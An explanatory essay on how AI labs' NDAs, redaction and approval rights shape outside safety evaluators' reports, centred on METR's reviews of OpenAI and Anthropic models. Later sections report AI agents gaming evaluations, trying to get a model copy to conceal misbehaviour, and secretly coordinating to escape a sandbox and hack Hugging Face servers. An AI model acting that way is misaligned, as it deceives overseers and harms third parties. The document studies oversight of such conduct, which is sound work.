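# Editorial and publication control when AI labs supply compute or access to outside safety researchers

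## What AI labs supply to outside researchers, and where control can enter

Editorial and publication control is a sponsor's power over what researchers write and whether their work appears. Medicine has long faced this question because drug companies pay for trials of their own drugs. It arises in AI safety because a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable ("frontier") models and keep much of what an outsider would want to examine on their own servers. A researcher who wants to know whether a new model could help someone break into a computer network usually needs something from the company that built it, such as access before release, free use of the model, internal documents or sometimes a place to work.

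An external evaluator is a person or organization outside an AI developer that tests the developer's models or examines its safety claims. The provider is the company that supplies the access, money, data or premises. The conditions providers ask for in return range from none to final approval over the text.

### The GPT-4 tests of 2023

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it asked more than 50 outside experts to probe the model. It also gave early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluations team, ARC Evals, later became METR. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document released with the model, describes how ARC tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new machines and gather resources without human help. ARC's staff put the model in a simple program loop that let it run code, reason step by step and hand work to copies of itself. They then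 gave it tasks such as carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person or installing a language model on a new server.

GPT-4 did badly at this in ARC's tests. But ARC had only earlier versions of the model and could not fine-tune them (train them further on the task). The version OpenAI released could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged that ARC would need to test that version, and do its own fine-tuning, before anyone could make a reliable judgement.

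Some people took METR's work on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for an audit. METR later asked them not to, and described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations. METR did all of this work under a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids a researcher to reveal information defined as confidential. It had no "right or responsibility to disclose our findings to anyone outside the labs". Nobody had formally agreed that the results would inform the release decision, and METR had less access than a proper evaluation needs.

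None of this suggests that OpenAI buried a result. It published ARC's finding alongside the limits of the test, and METR's *Evaluation reports*, a running list, has an entry for GPT-4 and Claude dated 17 March 2023. But if ARC had concluded that GPT-4 could spread by itself, ARC would have had no right to tell the public, according to METR's description of the terms.

### What each side gets

An outsider can also work without any arrangement with the company. Anyone can open an account, pay the listed price and publish the results, and the company has no say over the draft. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that most third-party assessments still rely on public information and public products. METR lists its tests of DeepSeek and Qwen models as "No company involvement" and those with OpenAI or Anthropic as "Partnership".

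That freedom comes with drawbacks. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that safety filters on a commercial product can hide the underlying model's capabilities, that usage limits may leave too few runs for sound statistics, and that researchers can find dangers only after release. The law is also unsettled. At a workshop that Stanford HAI described in *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), one speaker noted that existing protections cover security testing of software, but that the law still needs to explicitly protect tests for bias or harmful output.

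Compute credits, meaning free or discounted use of a provider's models or machines, are the smallest step up. METR accepts them, though it takes no payment for its evaluations. Its *Featured Research* page lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have given it access and tokens (the units in which providers meter text). METR (2026) reported that in March 2026 an attacker stole one of its keys to publicly available models and over three weeks ran up usage that would have cost about $600,000. The developer had granted the credits for free, and at the time there was no way to cap spending on that type of key. The attacker's usage doesn't show how much METR itself uses, but few nonprofits could have afforded the same allowance at list price.

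Early access to an unreleased model is harder to replace, because it is not sold on the open market. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists what the company gave evaluators of GPT-5: early snapshots of the model, versions with fewer safeguards, some internal test results, and for several groups the model's written-out reasoning. Evaluators sign NDAs. OpenAI offers all of them payment or credits, which some refuse, and it states that no payment depends on the result. Access has improved in at least one respect since ARC's day. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors of its o3 model had received the final launch candidates as well as early versions. Individual safety researchers can also apply for access through OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* programme.

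Some outsiders work for a few days as subject experts. The Financial Times (2023) reported that GPT-4's testers each spent 10 to 40 hours on the model and that most of those it interviewed earned about $100 an hour.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, outside researchers can help a developer by confirming that its internal tests were sound, studying the same question with different methods, or providing expertise it lacks. The developer can also cite their work when it defends a release.

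In another arrangement, the company runs the tests and writes the argument, and an outsider checks it. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR other material and an unredacted version of its own report on whether a Claude model might sabotage its work. METR assessed the reasoning and the redactions in the public version. OpenAI invited a similar review when it released its open-weight gpt-oss models. It had trained the models to be as dangerous as it could, an experiment too large for most outsiders to repeat, and asked assessors to criticise the method. It then recorded which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Such a reviewer sees more than almost anyone else outside the company, but starts from questions the company has framed. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that a review of method cannot catch errors that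 only show up when someone runs the test.

Outside researchers get still more access when they work on company premises or inside company systems. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking a subset of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and, according to METR, found several new vulnerabilities. For material too sensitive to send out, Brundage and colleagues suggest on-site sessions under a restrictive NDA. The researcher can see the documents, but the provider keeps them in the building, so the researcher may later lack the evidence needed to prove a disputed point.

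Grants and fellowships supply money or a salary, often with no special access. OpenAI, for instance, funds outside security researchers through a Cybersecurity Grant Program. The provider gets research on subjects it cares about and, usually, an early chance to assess the researchers. In joint papers, a company employee has the right to edit the text as a co-author, so the company can shape all of it without a review clause, though readers can see the employee's affiliation on the title page.

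### Two powers and a ladder of rights

Publication control is the power to decide whether and when findings appear, and editorial control is the power to decide what the published text contains, including its emphasis and conclusions. A company can have one without the other. For example, it might be able to delay a paper for six months but not change its text, or to remove a paragraph but not block the rest.

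Contracts and customs give the provider more or less of each. From weakest to strongest:

| Provider's right | What the provider can do | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| None | Read the work when everyone else does | Researcher |
| Notice | See the draft or learn the date beforehand, and prepare a reply | Researcher |
| Comment (pre-publication review) | Read the draft and propose changes | Researcher |
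| Redaction | Have specific information removed or paraphrased | Provider on that information, researcher on the rest |
| Approval | Refuse publication until the text satisfies it | Provider |

Current practice covers the whole range, from notice to required approval. METR sent companies a draft of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* "as a notice rather than a request for approval", though the process also included redactions, while OpenAI's standard terms require written approval. A provider with an approval right can both block a paper and demand changes, since it can make its approval conditional on them. The 2023 arrangement belongs at the approval end of the table. If an NDA covers the findings and grants no right to publish, every disclosure needs permission.

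The table describes formal rights, but a company can influence a publication without one. METR showed its account of the 2026 theft to several AI companies before publishing and made minor wording changes after their feedback. These changes are little cause for concern, since they were minor and the post was about METR's own security. But a researcher who depends on a company's goodwill may feel obliged to act on its comments.

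### One study from invitation to publication

A small laboratory that wants to test whether an unreleased model can carry out a cyberattack from start to finish first needs the provider to grant it access. Choosing who gets access can affect the results. For the GPT-4 tests, OpenAI selected people for their research or industry experience, and most had ties to English-speaking Western countries. OpenAI acknowledged that this had probably influenced how they interpreted risks and what they tested. It also suspected that its way of finding testers favoured risks that academics and AI firms were already concerned about. A company can skew the results this way unintentionally, and letting the chosen researchers publish freely does not make up for the questions that others would have asked.

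The next step is the contract. Brundage and colleagues describe such contracts as custom agreements whose terms the public rarely sees, and they find that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Scope here means the questions, dates, models and data that an agreement lets a researcher examine. For the cyberattack study, the provider decides whether the laboratory may only send questions to the model or may also look at its internal workings, what the laboratory learns about the training and safeguards, and whether it has days or weeks to work.

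The provider can also influence how evaluators test a model. OpenAI explained in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) that it gives evaluators guidance on how to draw out a model's full ability, and asks those who test capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding tool. There is a good technical reason for this, since a poor setup makes a model look weaker than it is. In OpenAI's own cyber tests, GPT-5.5 performed better when the surrounding software preserved relevant context over long tasks. Such advice should mostly raise the measured danger, whereas the usual worry is that a self-interested sponsor would try to lower it. Readers still need to know about the advice to interpret the score, because it gives the provider influence over the results before the report is written.

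The provider operates the servers while the tests run. It can end access, replace the model with a newer version, or decide whether to raise a usage limit.

When the outside laboratory then writes its draft, the provider can exercise whatever rights of notice, comment, redaction or approval the contract grants. The provider may also want publication to wait until the model's launch. Meanwhile, it prepares its own system card and chooses how to summarise the laboratory's findings there. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's where disclosure is appropriate, so that nobody takes its results out of context. An evaluator without the right to do this has to accept the company's summary. After publication, the provider decides which evaluators to invite next time.

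### What confidentiality is for

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this secret. Even Brundage and colleagues, who want much deeper outside auditing than exists today, accept that many details relevant to safety should stay confidential. But these reasons do not all justify the same restrictions.

Dangerous detail is the clearest reason to withhold part of a report. A report on whether a model can help make a pathogen may contain instructions for making one, and a report on safeguards may contain a prompt that defeats them. This justifies removing the instructions or the prompt, but not the score. SecureBio decides what hazardous material to withhold by using a set list, consulting people in universities, civil society and government, or both. It does not allow developers to redact results to conceal performance or unfavourable findings.

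Trade secrets are a harder case because a researcher can reveal one without noticing. Charnock and colleagues give the example of log-probabilities, the numbers a model assigns to possible next words, which a skilled reader can use to work out details of the model's size and architecture. I think this is the best argument for letting a provider read drafts, and it supports redacting the particular item. A launch date is also a secret, but it stops being one at launch, so it justifies only a short delay.

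Security flaws are also a reason to delay publication until the company has fixed them. The risk of a breach justifies requirements for how an evaluator stores what it receives. In May 2026, attackers probed METR's public systems for weaknesses, apparently seeking money and perhaps access to frontier models. During the same period, a bug made some output from sensitive models accessible, though METR believes nobody took it.

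When a provider shares records of real conversations, researchers can protect users' privacy by removing names and reporting totals, without changing the findings.

The risk of factual errors justifies giving companies a right to comment. Brundage and colleagues recommend structured opportunities for companies to correct mistakes, with protection against undue influence on the conclusions. OpenAI cites accuracy and confidentiality as its reasons for approving publications in advance. Accuracy alone seems too weak a reason for a veto, because researchers who learn of a mistake have good reason to fix it, and the company can publish a reply if the two sides still disagree.

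The remaining argument for an approval right is confidentiality. A company can argue that nobody can take back a leaked secret, and that only the company knows which details are secret. A right to redact named categories of information would address most of this concern without letting the company block the whole paper, but someone still has to decide which details belong in each category. METR's classification puts internal incidents at AI companies in its most sensitive class, along with model architectures and release dates. An account of such an incident could both help an attacker and embarrass the company, and it may be what the public most needs to read. SecureBio partly addresses this problem by stating, whenever it redacts material, whether the omission affects its conclusions.

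Confidentiality also limits what researchers can say outside their reports. Under the staff policy in METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026), employees may comment on AI companies using only public information. Except in official communication, they should also avoid sweeping remarks, such as saying that no company is close to a given capability. Even confirming that METR lacks access to a model is treated as a possible disclosure, because a listener could work out by elimination which models METR can access.

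## Rights to approve, redact and comment on the text

Confidentiality terms start to affect a report once the researcher sends the provider a draft. METR has published dates and terms for several of its projects with OpenAI and Anthropic, so outsiders can follow the progress of some drafts almost day by day.

### How a draft moves through review

METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 took about a month. On 11 February 2026, Anthropic gave a small team at METR the report with its proposed redactions. The two sides discussed it in a shared Slack channel and in comments on the document, and METR asked for more information on over two dozen points. METR sent Anthropic a draft of its review on 25 February, and Anthropic returned a revised version of its own report on 3 March. The next day METR submitted separate reviews of the original and revised reports for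 publication review. It published both reviews on 12 March, according to METR's *Updates*, a running list of its posts.

Anthropic read METR's criticism at two stages. At the first, Anthropic staff could dispute a point or fix the problem. The second, which came from the NDA between the two organizations, was mainly to remove sensitive information.

At OpenAI, the legal and communications teams do the final review. Lawyers can check a draft against the NDA. It is less obvious why communications staff should have to approve it, since their job is to protect the company's image. They do, however, need to know what will be published around a launch.

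The contract decides what counts as confidential, and the definition can be very broad. When METR studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in autumn 2026, Anthropic could redact any non-public information (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). That definition includes facts that are neither trade secrets nor dangerous to disclose.

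When a provider objects to a passage, the researcher can delete or reword it. In the Opus 4.6 review, METR reworded its description of one minor issue because it had revealed too much about changes in scale and training since Opus 4.5. If the researcher refuses, the outcome depends on whether the contract gives the provider the right to redact the text or the right to approve it.

METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, describes one such approval right. METR could freely publish anything that depended only on access the public by then had, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. If OpenAI had refused approval, METR could therefore still have published a report without the non-public evidence behind its judgement. METR's accounts of these terms do not mention an arbitrator or an appeal.

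### OpenAI's approval of the GPT-5 report

METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5 needed approval from both OpenAI teams. In return, METR got more access than it had before. Its CEO, Beth Barnes, said in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that this access and better methods had allowed a more meaningful evaluation than with past models.

Part of that access was an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions that METR asked OpenAI to confirm. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) includes a similar checklist for Anthropic. METR asked whether Anthropic had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant capability, and whether the model's written reasoning might look misleadingly innocent. An outsider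 with ordinary access has little chance of answering either question alone.

Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions to the GPT-5 report in a comment on the forum LessWrong. METR had removed details and specific language about the checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had given OpenAI on 1 August. Sato wrote that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone. He also thought the review was reasonable for a public report that METR did not intend as formal oversight.

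The checklist language is probably the most important loss for a reader, because METR's conclusion relied partly on OpenAI's assurances and their exact wording can matter a lot. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, METR published a summary of OpenAI's answers, including that no known evidence "would directly contradict METR's core results". A reader might want to know whether OpenAI had evidence that contradicted the results indirectly. METR considered its summary accurate but had not independently verified OpenAI's statements.

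On its checklist, Anthropic first said that it had put negligible training pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide bad intentions rather than drop them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

METR's notes on OpenAI's later models repeat the approval requirement. METR (2026) used almost the same footnote for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 as for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max the previous November. In both, it described an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential information and not interfere with conclusions about safety. It also warned readers not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. One of the few differences is that METR called the work a "pilot" in November and an "evaluation" in June.

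### The comparison missing from the gpt-oss review

The gpt-oss review, published in October 2025, shows more precisely what a provider can remove. OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity to see whether it would reach "High" capability under the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for handling dangerous capabilities.

METR reviewed the method. OpenAI accepted recommendations about drawing out dangerous capabilities or adding tests if they concerned catastrophic risk and OpenAI could carry them out within 14 business days. It gave the reviewers an early draft of its paper on the experiments, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a fine-tuned version of another model, o4-mini.

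METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR's own table lists eight as adopted and one urgent recommendation as partly addressed, which probably explains the difference. OpenAI adopted five of the seven recommendations for getting better performance out of the model but only two of the six for additional evaluations.

The partly addressed recommendation asked OpenAI to state clear criteria for calling a model High, and to justify its use of a biology test called ProtocolQA. OpenAI's earlier o3 model had beaten the expert baseline on all of the four biology tests except ProtocolQA. If a single test might keep a model from being called High, readers need to know how OpenAI decides. OpenAI replied that it makes a "holistic" judgement from test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence. METR raised the point again after it saw the published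 paper. OpenAI then said that it had registered internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the registration procedure.

METR's write-up of this exchange originally compared the published paper with the earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because OpenAI treats the content of pre-release drafts as confidential. METR complied, and said that this was the one material edit to the post and that its conclusions and takeaways had not changed after the review.

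That claim is plausible. METR still told readers that OpenAI had not published clear criteria and still listed the recommendation as only partly addressed. But readers can no longer see how OpenAI changed its paper after METR asked for the criteria. OpenAI may have removed a criterion that was in the draft, added an explanation where the draft had nothing on the subject, or made the wording vaguer. Removing a criterion would be much worse for OpenAI than adding an explanation, and METR's verdict is compatible with either. Readers lost evidence about how OpenAI responds to criticism, which was the subject of that part of the review.

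OpenAI's reason also covers all drafts, whether they contain a trade secret or an embarrassing sentence. Such a rule has some merit, because a company may show reviewers earlier and franker drafts if it knows that nobody will quote them. But the rule fits badly with a review meant to record what the company changed.

METR described the edit in a footnote, including the topic of the missing comparison. Without the footnote, readers could not have known that anything had been removed.

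### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic let METR comment publicly on what the company had cut from its own reports. The first case was *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic released it with an internal review and a review by METR.

METR had both the redacted and unredacted text. Anthropic asked it to judge how much the company had removed, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the redactions fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether any of them mattered to METR's disagreements. METR found the redactions reasonable but recommended that Anthropic at least summarise the hidden information about how much more capable Opus 4 was than an earlier model. In response, Anthropic added a line to the public report saying that it had given METR an estimate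 of the growth in effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. METR told readers that these estimates, and some details about Opus 4.1, were the only redactions material to its assessment.

Readers learn less from this than they would from the numbers, but they do learn where the hidden evidence is and that an outsider has read it. METR could not directly verify the compute estimates, so to some extent it was relaying Anthropic's claims.

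For Opus 4.6, METR applied the same criteria to five redactions and corrected some of the labels. Anthropic had labeled four as protecting intellectual property, but METR found that one of these contained commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property. METR also thought Anthropic could have published part of another redacted passage with little downside.

However, comments on redactions cover only the marked gaps in a document. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published information it had shared with METR only in private messages. The February 2026 report on automated research had no marked redactions for METR to comment on, but relied substantially on non-public evidence, as METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* notes.

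An early version of METR's October 2025 review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed problems in the meantime. A footnote gives the counts but doesn't include the omitted criticisms.

For its Opus 4.6 review in March 2026, METR published the original and updated versions side by side and advised readers to use the original. The versions differ in how they rate Anthropic's claim that its current training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous goals. In the original, METR mostly agreed with the claim but found "significant issues" with the reasoning. It objected that Anthropic's argument concentrated on reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, although bad goals could also arise at other stages. After Anthropic revised the argument, METR rated the reasoning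 sufficient and changed "mostly agree" to "agree". Peer review should lead to this kind of improvement, but someone who read only the update would not know that the argument had needed revision.

METR's May 2026 review covered Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, which Anthropic based mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Five of them initially gave answers that suggested the model might soon replace an entry-level researcher. After following up with them, Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but it told METR privately that one of the five had never directly answered the question. In the original review, METR listed this as a significant issue because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. In the update, METR wrote that it had no issues with Anthropic's presentation of the evidence, assuming the company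 would correct the text.

The published terms and results of these reviews were as follows.

| METR's review | Anthropic's power over the text | Changes in publication review |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage (Opus 4 and 4.1) | Publication review under an NDA | None |
| March 2026, sabotage (Opus 4.6) | Redaction and general veto | One minor issue reworded |
| May 2026, automated research | Redaction and general veto | No redactions |
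| October 2026, misalignment | Redaction and general veto | No redactions, minor changes after feedback |
| November 2026, speed of AI research | Redaction of any non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR said in March and May 2026 that it wanted to limit publication review to redactions and drop the veto. Anthropic still had a veto in October, when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, described a fairly light review based only on the company's internal report. They said the engagement predated Anthropic's announcement of new arrangements for independent evaluators, and that they expected later work to have different terms.

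In its November summary of the terms, METR said Anthropic had a right to redact but mentioned no general veto. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR opens its reports with a statement about redactions, as it did in its Frontier Risk Report, but the November statement was unusually blunt. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the secret, so METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

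Anthropic therefore appears to have had less formal power in November than in March, yet it removed far more, probably because METR had deeper access. METR had seen benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers, so much more of its argument relied on material that Anthropic wanted to keep confidential.

The loss matters more here because the evidence was ambiguous, and another expert might have read it differently. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were uncertain about it. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Thezvi regretted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks,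 which would help readers judge whether the acceleration could continue.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a post included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would be commercially sensitive and might give other developers a roadmap, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. The safety argument is serious, but it also coincides with Anthropic's commercial interest, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the redacted evidence would have helped a competitor.

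### Whether the conclusions really survived

METR has repeatedly said that publication review did not change its conclusions. Only METR and the companies can compare the submitted drafts with the published versions, so outsiders have to look for indirect evidence.

Some of the evidence supports METR, because labs with approval rights have let it publish unfavourable findings. OpenAI approved a report in which METR wrote that it had detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. METR's estimate of the length of task the model could complete half the time ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted the cheating. The report also mentioned incidents in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Anthropic had a veto but let METR publish its judgement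 that Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Even the heavily redacted November work came with a disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

A provider that wanted to suppress criticism would have tried to remove passages like these first. But in each of these Anthropic reviews, METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe was low, and it found GPT-5.6 Sol below OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement. None of these cases shows what a provider would do if, a week before launch, a draft called a model too dangerous to release. The assurances also cover only changes made after METR submitted its text, and a researcher who knows that communications staff will read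 a draft may leave a sentence out before anyone asks.

### How comments change emphasis

A provider's comments can change how a report reads even when it blocks nothing. METR's two reviews of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic could have vetoed but did not, contain a small example. In the original, METR wrote that the changes in scale and training since Opus 4.5 were "significant enough" that the older model's good behaviour offered no strong reassurance about the new one. In the update, METR called the changes "plausibly significant enough" and dropped a request that Anthropic support its claim with experiments.

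The only passage METR reworded in publication review was also about this. METR reported that rewording for both versions, so the extra "plausibly" more likely reflects Anthropic's revision or a change of mind at METR. Either way, the criticism became milder, and readers can notice this only because METR published both texts.

Private answers to criticism have a larger effect. METR had listed as a significant issue that Anthropic had not said enough about whether its training tasks reward power-seeking. It reduced the issue to minor after Anthropic shared further results from an automated scan of those tasks and described a human check. METR had also questioned why Opus 4.6 refused fewer safety-research tasks than earlier models. It withdrew that objection after Anthropic explained the cause in private, but readers never learned the explanation.

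METR was right to change its mind if the answers were good. But a provider has much more reason to volunteer facts that weaken a criticism than facts that strengthen it, so even an honest reviewer could end up with too favourable a view.

The Anthropic reviews also contain evidence against this worry. Anthropic told METR that its own experiments with SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can carry out a hidden task unnoticed, had methodological problems. The correction suggested that Opus 4.6 was less capable of such sabotage than Anthropic had reported, but it also made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors elsewhere in the risk report, and METR published that reaction. Anthropic's admission about pressure on the model's reasoning also went against its interest. Anthropic made both disclosures in exchanges where METR was asking detailed questions. A researcher who receives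 a list of comments on a finished draft may not get to ask such questions.

### Papers with company co-authors

Outside researchers who write a paper with company staff may be affected by the company's internal publication rules even if they haven't signed anything. The employee usually needs the employer's permission to publish, so publication has to wait for it. If the paper contains nothing that belongs to the company, the outsiders can remove the employee's name and publish anyway, but they then lose a colleague and perhaps the access that made the work possible.

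Google's rules have received the most press attention. Reuters reported in December 2020 that the company had introduced an extra review for papers on sensitive topics and, in at least three cases, had asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. A senior manager reviewing one paper, on systems that recommend content, told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone". According to Reuters, a draft had raised concerns that such systems can promote disinformation and political polarization, while the published version said they can promote accurate information and diversity of content. The published paper did not credit the Google researchers, and Reuters could not determine why.

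The rules later became stricter for commercial reasons. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported in *DeepMind slows down research releases to keep competitive edge in AI race* that Google DeepMind delayed "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Current and former staff described reluctance to release work that made Google's Gemini models look bad compared with their rivals, and one said the company had blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT. A person close to DeepMind told the newspaper that the company does not block papers about security vulnerabilities.

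Most of this reporting relies on unnamed staff, and it concerns company research in general rather than joint safety papers. The embargo would still be a problem for an outside co-author, since a safety result about a current model can be out of date after six months. Readers also get less warning than with METR's reviews, because joint papers do not normally carry a redaction statement, so readers can't tell whether internal reviewers asked for changes.

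### Agreements that hide themselves

Readers cannot account for a provider's influence if the agreement forbids the researcher to mention the provider. This happened with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organization Epoch AI created to test AI models. OpenAI paid for the work, but Epoch did not say so when it announced the benchmark in November 2024. Epoch added an acknowledgement to its paper in December, around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported its score on the problems.

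In January 2025, a contractor for Epoch complained on LessWrong that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, replied that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing its funding source and OpenAI's access to much of the data. He called the lack of transparency a mistake and wrote that Epoch should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the material.

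None of this is evidence that OpenAI edited Epoch's paper or interfered with its results, but the secrecy still did harm. Some mathematicians might have declined to help, or asked for different terms, if they had known that a company selling AI models would receive their problems and solutions. Readers of the first o3 score also had little reason to ask whether OpenAI, which reported the score, had seen the test.

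Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and access from the start. It then explained publicly that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see the solutions to all but a held-out set. Epoch could use that set to check whether a model did better on problems whose solutions OpenAI had seen.

More recent agreements have let evaluators disclose the relationship. During the reviews that METR published in March and May 2026, Anthropic let METR say publicly that the work was under way. METR states OpenAI's approval requirement in a note at the top of its reports.

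## Control over questions, data and time

A provider that never edits a draft can still influence its content, because researchers can only report on what they were able to examine. Drug companies have this power when they choose which older treatment a new drug is tested against in a trial. An AI company can have it by choosing an investigation's questions, dates, records, tools and length.

An unusually well-documented case began in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. AI agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible. On 29 July it announced that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, would assess the models' behaviour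 and publish the terms, scope and findings of their work.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood conducted the investigation. Their 91-page analysis appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms and process in enough detail to show how OpenAI's decisions affected what they found.

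### What METR had asked for

On 28 July, the day before the agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for how outsiders should investigate serious incidents of this kind. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the access METR wanted, some of which the agreement provided.

| | METR's proposal | What the investigators got |
|---|---|---|
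| Models | Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not of the main model |
| Records | Complete transcripts or test environments | Eventually about 1,300 transcripts, with the agents' written reasoning |
| Staff | Interviews | In-depth conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Training | Search the training data for similar incidents | Out of scope |
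| Time | Weeks or months | Six days on OpenAI's premises |

METR had also said that a narrower first investigation could give the public basic facts sooner, and the work at OpenAI fits that description. The investigators called the work "brief" in their title and described their answers as "preliminary".

The investigators could not run OpenAI's internal research model, which was a serious gap. They estimated that this model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other 5%. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. It had announced this before the agreement, and it had an obvious safety reason to do so, since the model had just attacked another company. But the investigators could only read what the model had done, and could not test whether it would do the same in a slightly different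 situation.

### The seven questions

The two sides agreed on seven questions about the attack:

1. Which models were involved, and were they in use inside OpenAI, only being tested, or never intended for release?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents receive?
3. What were the agents' key actions, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal what they were doing?
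6. Did different copies of the models collaborate significantly, and how?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute to the misbehaviour?

The first six closely resemble questions in METR's own proposal. OpenAI asked for the seventh.

The question was reasonable, because impossible tasks clearly played some part in the incident. In the ExploitGym test, an agent must break into a program through one particular weakness, and the test's creators estimate that this is impossible for roughly 30–40% of the programs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reported that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models before the incident. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

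But the agreement excluded the matching question about OpenAI's training. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took requests from one another. The investigators could not follow this up, but OpenAI did, and wrote that it believes the unauthorized communication began as a generalization from multi-agent training. It also found that severe forms became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model.

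These admissions reflect badly on OpenAI, which is some reason to believe them. Still, the outside investigators could examine whether a badly designed test had contributed, but readers have to rely on OpenAI's account of what role its training played. Someone who read only the outside report could easily blame the test too much.

Other exclusions also came from METR's list. The outside investigators could not examine whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Because the broader pattern was out of scope, they had no mandate to check OpenAI's statement in late July that it had found no other activity as severe or as large as the attack on Hugging Face.

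The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent another breach. These exclusions mattered more for judging the company than for understanding the agents. For example, OpenAI disclosed that an internal team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Another AI company would probably learn a lot from knowing why the warning didn't reach those leaders, but the outside team had no authority to ask.

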